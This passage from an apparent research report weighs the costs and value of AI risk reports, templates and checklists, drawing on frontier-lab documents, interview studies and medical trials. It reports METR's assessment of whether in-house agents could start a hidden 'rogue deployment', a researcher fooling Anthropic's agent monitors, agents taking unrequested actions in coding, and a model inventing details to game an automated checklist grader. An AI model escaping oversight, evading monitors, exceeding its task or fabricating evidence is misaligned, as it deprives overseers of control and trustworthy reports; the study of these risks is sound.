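| Risk Report | Every three to six months | Threats, safeguards and overall risk across the models in scope |
| System card | With a model's release | Tests and safeguards for that model |
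| Update between Risk Reports | When a model is much more capable or poses much greater risks | What has changed since the earlier analysis |

An Anthropic Risk Report covers every publicly available model and any in-house model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Anthropic must describe the test results and safeguards, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and report any departures from the practices in the previous report. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

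The biology section of the Fable 5 card has some 15 pages on tests and conclusions, followed by about a page on how the new results affect the most recent Risk Report. There was no need to explain every threat again, but the tests still had to be run and described. Building on the earlier report therefore mainly reduces the reasoning and background text needed.

Anthropic still writes cards for less powerful models. Three weeks after the Fable 5 card, it issued a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model it judged not to advance its capability frontier. Periodic reports have therefore reduced repetition within the cards but not the number of cards.

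#### How often to report

Anthropic's policy once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because teams had put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. This is one of the few published statements by a developer that a reporting or testing schedule harmed the work it was meant to support. Anthropic had to follow the schedule, so it may have had an interest in loosening it, but the policy explains how the harm occurred, and that explanation is consistent with the shortage of specialists.

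In July 2026 Anthropic made another change to protect the authors' time. A Risk Report now describes the company's models and activities on a fixed date up to 30 days before publication, so staff no longer have to add last-minute developments. As a result, a report can be a month old when it appears, and readers may then wait up to six months for the next one. The updates for much more capable models limit this problem, but Anthropic decides which models count as much more capable.

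#### Who reviews a Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the first draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve the report. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with its own oversight role. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and could object if the public version were misleading.

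A full outside review is required only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at other times. A reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led development of Anthropic's new policy, explains this late threshold in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). A reviewer needs expertise, access to secrets and no ties to the company, but many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety field and may donate to the nonprofits that could do the work. Anthropic also could not easily answer a reviewer's unfair criticism without revealing confidential details. Karnofsky hoped that a future requirement would encourage Anthropic and reviewers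 to practise now.

METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR's *Featured Research* page dates the review to 8 May, more than ten weeks after the report came out. The policy specifies 30 days, but that period starts when a reviewer receives the text, and METR's review was not compulsory.

Critics doubt that the procedure constrains Anthropic much. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic does not treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments. Karnofsky accepts that the policy cannot force a company to write good reports. He relies on outsiders to compare different companies' reports, but reports with different tests and lengths are difficult to compare.

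### When writing changed a decision

Karnofsky's post is also the most useful staff account of how writing a report helps its authors. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky worked on the report meant to explain to the board and the public why the company thought these protections met its standard. The authors had to collect information from many parts of the company, and he thought this gave them a much clearer view of the weakest points and the most important assumptions.

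The report influenced later decisions. When staff proposed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. This didn't prevent every change, but it gave someone a reason to object. A few hours of writing could therefore have affected the safeguards long after publication. However, Karnofsky doesn't say how many hours the report took or give an example of a proposal that the company dropped, and he had a stake in the policy's success.

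Karnofsky also acknowledges a harmful effect of the old policy. A finding that a model had crossed one of the highest danger thresholds could have required Anthropic to pause development, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of these thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but the incentive was clear.

Under Anthropic's new policy, admitting to a high risk no longer triggers an automatic pause, so the company has less reason to avoid admitting one. Karnofsky expects this to make the reports more honest. It could also make them less effective at slowing the company down, and the published record is too short to show which effect is larger.

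He also warned that safety staff do much of the work such policies create, and that demanding rules can divert them from more important problems or lead them to satisfy the wording of a rule instead of its purpose. Outsiders who judge a company's commitment to safety by the length of its report could therefore be misled. A company might publish a short report because it sensibly kept its experts on urgent safety work, or a long one because it took them off that work.

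### One outside report on four companies

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used AI agents in-house. METR assessed the companies over a period instead of waiting for a particular model to launch.

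METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, incidents that the companies reported privately, and information about their monitoring. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The three main parts of the analysis take up about 30 pages, a tenth of the length of Anthropic's Fable 5 card. METR's narrow question and single set of authors probably explain much of the difference.

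A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its agents, as Charnock and colleagues also describe. He succeeded with modest effort, though METR believes the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. For an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, the company shared existing internal documents and answered questions in writing and in conversation. This takes less work for the developer, but a reviewer who only reads documents would be less likely to find that the monitors can fail.

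METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, adds that the companies had no right to approve the final text. These terms make the report more independent but hide part of its cost, since donors paid METR's staff, while the companies' own staff had to answer questions and arrange access.

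One outside author can ask all four companies the same questions, whereas the companies' own system cards don't all cover the same ones. The outside author still depends on what the companies write, since METR drew some of its incidents from published system cards. A joint report is therefore more likely to replace the cards' sections on in-house risk than the whole cards.

METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than a separate assessment at each public release. However, METR published its report on February and March seven weeks after the end of March. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so part of the period for which the finding could be relied on had passed before anyone could read it.

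## Interviews and user tests with writers and readers

Finished reports show little about the writing process, such as which questions confused staff or how long they waited for a colleague's answer. Researchers have interviewed people who fill in AI documentation and, less often, watched them work. Most participants build ordinary AI products, such as image-recognition software, but one study includes staff from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

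### Testing templates for the EU AI Act

Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) published three free templates in *TechOps* for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires, and tested them with users. The data template covers where a dataset came from, how staff cleaned and labelled it, and how long the company will keep it. The model template covers design, training, test results and bias. The application template describes the finished product, including its purpose, its risk category under the Act, how people supervise it and what happens after an incident. Each team documents its own part and refers to the others' documents, so a data team doesn't need to know about every product that uses its data.

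Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people: seven researchers at companies, two developers, three managers, a data scientist and two academic lawyers. They found some participants through the contacts of earlier interviewees. They had also wanted to interview auditors, but their list of participants includes no auditors or regulators. The templates went through three rounds of changes.

| Difficulty | People who raised it | Response |
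|---|---|---|
| Did not know what the Act requires them to document | 13 | Boxes that explain the law and the matching technical steps |
| The same information belongs in several templates | 8 | Colours that mark what to take from the data and model documents |
| Too much material for someone with one task | 7 | A format that software can partly fill in |
| Could not see why they should record hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | 2 | Examples, such as how these settings can make a loan model unfair |
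| Unsure how to protect trade secrets | 2 | Advice to describe the type of model but not, for example, how the company fine-tuned it |

All 13 people who didn't know the Act's requirements were non-lawyers, and every lawyer knew them. Most of the changes therefore added explanations, which probably helped the non-lawyers but also made the templates longer for those who already found them overwhelming, so the team built a web version in which readers can open only the sections they need.

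Five of the seven people who worried about the amount of material still found TechOps easier to follow than other templates. They found the questions in datasheets, which are questionnaires about a dataset, more abstract and so harder to answer. A long form with specific questions may be less work than a short one with abstract questions.

Lucaj and colleagues tested the templates by documenting a dataset of skin tones, a program that outlines people in photographs, and a system that warns of danger on construction sites. None of these was a frontier model. The outlining program has one task, and its makers could compare its errors with those of a trained person taking body measurements. A frontier model has far more uses, and the hardest parts of its report are judging whether testers brought out its full abilities and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Loosley had also led the fairness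 study behind the skin-tone data, so the team probably had easier access to the answers than most users would.

Lucaj and colleagues concede that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain. They advise organisations to adapt the templates to their own needs, which would make the work more manageable but the results less consistent between companies.

### Time, rewards and other people's answers

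Practitioners had raised similar problems before the AI Act. In 2020, Madaio, Vaughan, Stark and Wallach of Microsoft Research designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. They asked the practitioners how they already dealt with unfair systems, what they wanted or feared from a checklist, and how their organisations might use one. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers recognised that a procedure cannot by itself resolve conflicts between values.

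Users who volunteer to help design a checklist can identify confusing questions, but their approval is weak evidence that their colleagues will use it. Volunteers probably care more about the checklist than average, and they complete it without a launch deadline. A frontier developer that consulted only its safety team about a template might get a similarly favourable impression.

The choice of users also matters. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), researchers first interviewed compliance experts, who gave them two design requirements. Two more emerged when AI practitioners joined the work, and the template went through five versions. Compliance experts alone might have missed half of the requirements.

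Lack of time is a common complaint. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), the leader of a public health team said the team would start fairness work during data collection if it had enough time, resources and control. Seven interviewees said that practitioners often have no incentive to discuss the critical questions on a checklist. One of them, an AI and health researcher, thought the questions were good but said that questions alone are not enough to make people examine their own designs.

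These two problems can lead to box-ticking even among people who support the checklist's aims. An engineer with ten minutes before a deadline has time to write an acceptable answer but not to reconsider the design. The law gives a frontier developer a reason to submit a complete report, but the engineer who writes an answer may get no credit for making it useful.

The person filling in the form often doesn't have the answer. Three of the people who tried TechOps worried about having to describe work they had not done, such as how an outside supplier had prepared its data. Frontier developers have the same problem when a test comes from a contractor or when security staff know details that the report's author isn't allowed to see. A template can specify which team should answer, but a manager still has to give that team time to do it.

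#### Two copies of the same facts

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a laboratory study in which researchers watched people write model cards. Some participants used DocML, a tool that keeps the card in the notebook, a file that combines the model's code with notes. The others edited a card outside the notebook.

Participants without DocML spent a long time comparing the card with the notes. Most then updated only the card, so the two no longer matched. DocML prevented this for all but two of its users because it stored the text in the notebook and displayed it in the card. A shared source could also have prevented the conflicting risk ratings in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, but it would have repeated any false statement in both places.

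DocML also led participants to consider more of the topics a model card should cover, but under time pressure they tended to add fewer sections of their own. This could be a disadvantage for frontier models, because a new danger may not fit any existing heading. Participants had little time to learn the tool, so regular users might behave differently.

### Companies' experience of the Hiroshima questionnaire

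The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 to agree on international guidelines for advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework for the process. Participants answered 39 questions, such as how they find risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD published their answers. Most of the questions are about the organisation as a whole, so the answers are more like a safety framework than a model report.

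*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Participants included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, several telecommunications companies and a South Korean preparatory school. The median length was about 18 pages, but large developers answered the same questions at very different lengths. Anthropic's report was 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

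#### What the writers found difficult

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the framework's first 19 participants, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. These included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a frontier developer or a telecom company.

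The effort depended on what a company had already written. Some interviewees mainly reorganised published material, while others had to collect new information and prepare more documents. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the project to other departments and coordinate their answers. Interviewees also said that people inside and outside their companies did not yet understand why the framework mattered, which would make it harder to get help from busy colleagues.

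Many interviewees found some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole company, and companies that both build and use AI didn't know which role to write about. As a result, the reports differed in scope. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 that described company-wide practice, ten that combined it with information about specific models, and one that focused more on models. A reader comparing two of these reports may therefore be comparing one company's general policy with another's treatment of a single product.

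Writers also had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and the company's own employees. A business customer may want test procedures that would mean little to a member of the public. Ema and colleagues suggest that each company name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take one sentence, but people at the company would first have to agree on who the main audience is.

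Smaller companies and service providers often lacked the information needed for documentation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may know little about the training data, and Bogen and colleagues found that relevant facts were often spread among clients, partners and separate departments. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, but its report was still 43 pages long.

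#### Complete answers with little detail

The OECD checks that a participant has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true or informative, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company can therefore pass with very general answers. Many of the original questions also asked only whether an organisation did something. When asked about privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining what these involved.

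Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Few included measurements such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and larger companies were especially likely to do so because they had already published a lot. The linked pages may change, which makes it hard to compare a company's answers between years.

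Some of this criticism applies to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which donate to the Brookings Institution. Brookings published the report with the Center for Democracy & Technology, and one of the report's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. Readers can check many of the findings against the public submissions, but not those from the survey and interviews.

#### Whether to rank the answers

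At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. Ema and colleagues agree that crude scores could discourage participation or lead companies to write their reports just to score well. The risk is greater in a voluntary scheme, because a company could get a bad mark for submitting a modest report but would get no mark if it submitted nothing.

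However, the objectors may have included companies that would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation if readers can't see how it differs from others, and that companies may resist comparisons that expose their weaknesses. A fair compromise might be to publish which facts each report contains, without combining them into a total. This would still put some pressure on companies but give them less reason to argue about the weight of each question.

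#### Revisions to the questionnaire

The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in ten countries in summer 2024. The organisations asked the OECD to combine repetitive questions, clarify the instructions and match other voluntary reporting schemes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says the OECD planned to map existing schemes to avoid duplicated work.

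Ema's interviewees still complained about overlapping and unclear questions after the launch, so the revision had not fully solved the problem the pilot identified. In *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's summary of the first 19 reports, participants suggested drop-down menus, clearer guidance and separate modules for different roles.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has a simpler structure and separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This addresses one of the main complaints and could make reports within each group easier to compare, though a company with several roles still has to decide what to cover.

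More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, pledged to complete the new version, though pledges are weaker evidence than completed reports. Mistral had helped develop the original framework but was not among the 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop it had submitted a report, so even organisations that knew the form well often did not use it.

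### Reported effort and actual hours

The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find information and coordinate their answers. For the original 39 questions, that would be about five or six minutes each, which is enough time to paste in approved text but hardly enough to get new information from another department. The OECD does not present this figure as a measurement, and Ema's interviews suggest that finding information and coordinating answers were often the hard part.

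**Example – A four-hour questionnaire**

A policy officer at a hypothetical company spends four hours entering answers for a report. Eight colleagues spend three hours each finding and checking the facts, and two lawyers spend six hours each reviewing the draft. The report takes 40 hours in total, but if an interviewer asks only the officer how long it took, the officer may truthfully say four hours, counting only their own time.

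Interviews are better at finding the source of a difficulty than at measuring how much time it takes. If the person who drafted the answers didn't understand a question, that is direct evidence that the question needs work. When several writers say they had to chase other departments, the company can look at how it assigns the task. But the number of people who mention a problem does not show how much time it takes. In the TechOps interviews, eight people raised duplication and two raised trade secrets, but one dispute over a trade secret could take longer than all the copying.

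Participants' interests may also shape their accounts. A company that wants lighter rules may emphasise the burden, while one that wants credit for volunteering may emphasise the benefits. Interviewees may also remember a tense week of legal review better than many short requests to colleagues. Time sheets and records of document changes would help check these accounts.

Many of Ema's interviewees said the questionnaire had improved coordination between departments. This is plausible, because staff have to settle who is responsible for a risk before they can write that down. But better coordination does not necessarily make models safer. To find out whether the questionnaire reduced risk, researchers would need to compare outcomes with and without it, as some trials of checklists in other fields have done.

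### Tests with readers

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports a study of how people read documentation. In hour-long sessions, participants explored standard model cards, an interactive version and another type of report on a model's robustness. They described their thoughts aloud, while a researcher asked what they understood and what else they needed. Watching where readers hesitate or look in the wrong place reveals confusion that a satisfaction survey would miss.

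All the participants had seen some documentation for AI models, but only six already knew about model cards and two about the robustness reports. Familiarity has probably grown since 2022. But even specialists in machine learning and AI ethics needed an introduction to the format, so a company should not assume that a customer or official will know where to look. With only about 11 hours of recorded video, the study is better suited to finding problems than to estimating how common they are.

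Some companies in the Hiroshima process read one another's reports. Ema's interviewees noticed that the level of detail varied widely, and they found it hard to decide how much to include in their own. Some suggested a word or page limit because long reports were hard to read. A limit would help with both problems, but it could remove the evidence that a specialist needs.

Bogen and colleagues surveyed a wider group, including researchers, policymakers, public interest groups and companies that build or use AI. They received 110 responses through channels such as LinkedIn and email lists, so the respondents do not represent all potential readers. About half knew of the framework but not in detail. Public reports can't help customers choose a supplier if the customers don't know about them.

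Bogen and colleagues say that companies that buy AI systems could use information on safety tests, known limitations, outside audits and the origin of the data. They suggest pairing an accessible summary with technical annexes, and letting readers filter the reports by type and size of organisation.

Researchers could test whether officials can use a model report, not just whether they like it, by giving them a real one and asking them to answer specific questions from it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, one question could cover the finding about unrequested actions in coding tasks, which is easy to miss. The researchers would record how many officials answered correctly and how long they took, then repeat the test with new readers and a version of the card that gives the finding its own heading. If more of the second group found it, OpenAI could make its next card more useful without running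 another evaluation.

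## Trials of checklists and reporting standards

Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some frontier developers wrote risk reports with a checklist or template and others wrote them without one. Without such a trial, it is hard to tell whether a checklist improved the reports or they would have improved anyway, for example because of a new law. The nearest evidence is by analogy, from smaller AI models, scientific papers and surgery.

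### Fuller cards for models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, most of them far smaller than frontier models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Only 2% covered environmental impact, and software had generated most of those sections from a standard text.

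Popular models had longer cards. To test whether the cards made them popular, a Hugging Face employee who co-authored the study wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Liang and colleagues then compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new card, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

The employee added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, while those of the comparison models rose by 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the comparison models did not change significantly.

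Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't easily explain why only the second batch gained. With 16 models, a few that became popular for unrelated reasons could have raised the average. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and call for larger, randomised studies.

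Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a risk report succeeds, because a model card that effectively warns people against an unsafe use may reduce downloads.

The study's most useful figure for estimating the cost of documentation may be the writing time, which was about 40 minutes per card. Each card ran to almost 600 words, and all 42 took about 28 hours. This is one of the few measured times for writing AI documentation. It applies to short descriptions of finished models, written by someone who knew the format well and probably had no new tests to run or lawyers to consult. A frontier developer could expect to write the factual parts of a report at about that speed, but not the parts that need analysis or a decision.

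*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a related study, simulated the effect of removing part of a dataset's card. The researchers trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank from its card, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the section on how to use the data lowered the average prediction by 0.0185. No users saw the shortened cards, so the result is better evidence of how the model makes predictions than of how people would respond. The researchers suggest a randomised trial as the next step.

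### An automated check on authors' answers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. Its 15 questions cover topics such as limitations, computing resources and measures of statistical error. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could help authors with the checklist. Before the 2024 deadline, volunteers could submit a draft to an assistant built on GPT-4, which compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. The assistant received 234 submissions covering 184 papers.

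About 70% of the authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant found it useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. Only 63 of the 539 people who registered completed both surveys, and their enthusiasm fell after they tried the assistant. Of 52 comments on problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about the assistant being too strict. In one case it treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and asked for details of the set-up.

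The assistant also flagged at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement. An author who receives that many warnings, some of them wrong, has to spend time working out which ones matter.

Many authors responded by improving their checklist answers more than their papers. Of the 35 who described specific changes, 14 planned to expand their justifications and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Longer answers may be more informative, but the experiment had no control group, and authors might have made some of these changes anyway because they often revise just before a deadline.

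The assistant's ratings were unstable too. When authors changed a justification, the rating improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, it improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time. Some of those shifts may reflect edits to the paper, but others were probably random.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could cheat the assistant. They told another language model to rewrite the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Among other tricks, the second model invented a description of computer hardware and a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant accepted both. A regulator who marked a frontier developer's form without checking the records behind it could make the same mistake.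 Goldberg and colleagues designed the assistant to help authors, not to police them, and recommend randomised experiments to test whether it improves papers.

Little research has followed up directly on risk reports. In a preliminary study for *RiskRAG* (2025), people who used AI at work read an ordinary model card and a report from a tool meant to improve risk reporting, in random order. Each participant read about two different models so that the results would not depend on the type of model. Participants rated the new report more favourably, but their ratings don't show whether they understood the risks better. All of them were men under 40 in non-managerial technical jobs in the United States.

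### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Much stronger data on checklists come from hospitals. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud in stages before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

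Two before-and-after studies of surgical safety checklists had very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had made public reporting of checklist use mandatory.

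| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Number studied, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the data on complications | Data sheets from trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative health records |
| Introduction of the checklist | Local leader, training and feedback on weak areas | Varied by hospital; no formal team training required |

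The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist saved about 64 lives in three months. But the data rule out a reduction close to the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate almost halved.

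#### Recorded use and true use

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study. A nurse can tick a box even if the team never stopped to talk, and a hospital whose figures are public has a reason not to check them closely.

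Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed every item on the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall among the others. Staff may have skipped items in the most urgent cases, where patients were more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

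#### Training

In the eight-hospital study, local leaders taught staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the main investigators visited every site. Ontario required no formal team training before public reporting began, but 97 of its 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, so few simply handed out a form. The quality of these programmes may have varied widely.

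Training has not always been enough elsewhere. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients whose surgical teams were trained with a video and group sessions. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. In an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching, deaths stayed at about 1%, although infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

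#### Patients and study design

The two studies also covered different patients. About 61% of Ontario's procedures were on outpatients, compared with about 10% in the earlier study, so Ontario had less room for improvement. It is fairer to compare Ontario with the earlier study's four hospitals in high-income countries, one of which was in Toronto. The death rate in those four fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, but the complication rate fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

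Staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them and may have been more careful for that reason (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues could not exclude this, but they found that the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss complications but are more reliable for deaths. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada criticised the study's method and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods, and they feared that the study would harm patients. They had first-hand knowledge of the programme but also a stake in its reputation.

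Neither study had a control group. Haynes and colleagues decided against assigning the checklist to some operating rooms at random, because staff would have carried the habit from one room to another. Urbach and colleagues reply that researchers could have randomised whole hospitals instead, and note that by 2014 nobody had shown in a randomised trial that the checklist works.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review, describes a Scottish study that comes closer to a controlled comparison. Surgical deaths fell by a relative 36.6% when the checklist was introduced, while patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely cause. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, and other parts could have helped surgical patients too.

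#### What changed in the operating room

The hospital-level results from 2009 give some idea of how a checklist works. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Doctors already knew that well-timed antibiotics prevent infection, so the checklist very plausibly caused much of that improvement.

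At another hospital, staff carried out all six safety steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care in ways that nobody recorded. Some of the fall could also be chance. A checklist's effect is most credible when the checklist changes a specific step already known to work.

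### CONSORT and the reporting of medical trials

CONSORT lists the facts that researchers should report when they publish a randomised medical trial, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and who knew which treatment each patient received. Surgical checklists, by contrast, list actions to take. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM, but caution that not every lesson from older fields will apply to AI.

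Medical journals can endorse CONSORT by mentioning the checklist in their instructions to authors, or actively implement it by requiring authors to submit a completed copy. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* reports a trial of a CONSORT website at journals that endorsed the checklist but did not require a completed copy, so authors were free to ignore it.

A 2006 review by Plint and colleagues examined journals that had endorsed the CONSORT checklist and found that its use was associated with better reporting. Turner, Moher and colleagues (2011) describe this result in *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* but add that some of the underlying studies had poor methods. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, so the association can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

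A better total score can also hide gaps, so reviewers need to look at individual items, as Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) did in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. Their summary of a later review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, covers 27 outcomes: the 22 items on the 2001 CONSORT checklist, four more detailed items on blinding and a total score.

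A new edition of a checklist does not necessarily improve the reporting of every item. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* compares trials of certain dietary fibres and heart disease risk published before 2010, when a new version of CONSORT came out, with those published from 2010 onwards. Reporting improved significantly for 15 of 36 items, including how researchers generated the random sequence and whether they discussed limitations. The other 21 showed no significant change, though some of these may have been well reported already.

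The size of the improvements is also uncertain. The odds of reporting the random sequence were 15 times higher in the later trials, but the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 709. An interval this wide usually means that very few trials in one group reported the item. Research standards may also have risen over the same years for other reasons.

The evidence is stronger for tools that help researchers as they write. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested COBWEB, which breaks each CONSORT item into bullet points and shows an example of adequate reporting beside them. According to *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, this randomised trial found a large effect. The review found 14 interventions to help researchers comply with reporting guidelines, but only six had been evaluated.

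STREAM's sample answers offer similar help, so they may be more useful to a developer than the list of criteria alone. But the COBWEB result is about the quality of people's reporting, and fuller answers could easily take longer to write.

### How far the results apply to frontier reports

The fall in deaths at the eight hospitals is almost no help in estimating how much safer a template would make AI. Surgical teams perform similar operations every day, so the same steps remain useful from one patient to the next, and researchers can count deaths and infections among thousands of people. A frontier model report describes an assessment that the company may never repeat in the same form, because the next model will have new abilities and need new tests. The catastrophes these reports are meant to help prevent are also too rare for researchers to compare how often they happen with and without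 a checklist.

Some of the work around a report, however, is the same for every release. Someone has to confirm which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the risk rating in the summary matches the one in the detailed analysis. If two people had spent perhaps half an hour reading a short list of such checks aloud before publication, they might have caught the wrong rating in Anthropic's Fable 5 summary.

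CONSORT is a closer match to STREAM because both cover how to describe finished work. But medical researchers largely agree on how to run a randomised trial, and there is no similar agreement on how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Medical journals also have editors, who can hold back a paper until its authors supply a missing detail, whereas a frontier developer publishes its own report. The EU's AI Office is the nearest equivalent to an editor, but the Code of Practice sets its own reporting requirements and doesn't make developers submit a completed STREAM form. STREAM therefore has even less force than a checklist that a journal merely endorses.

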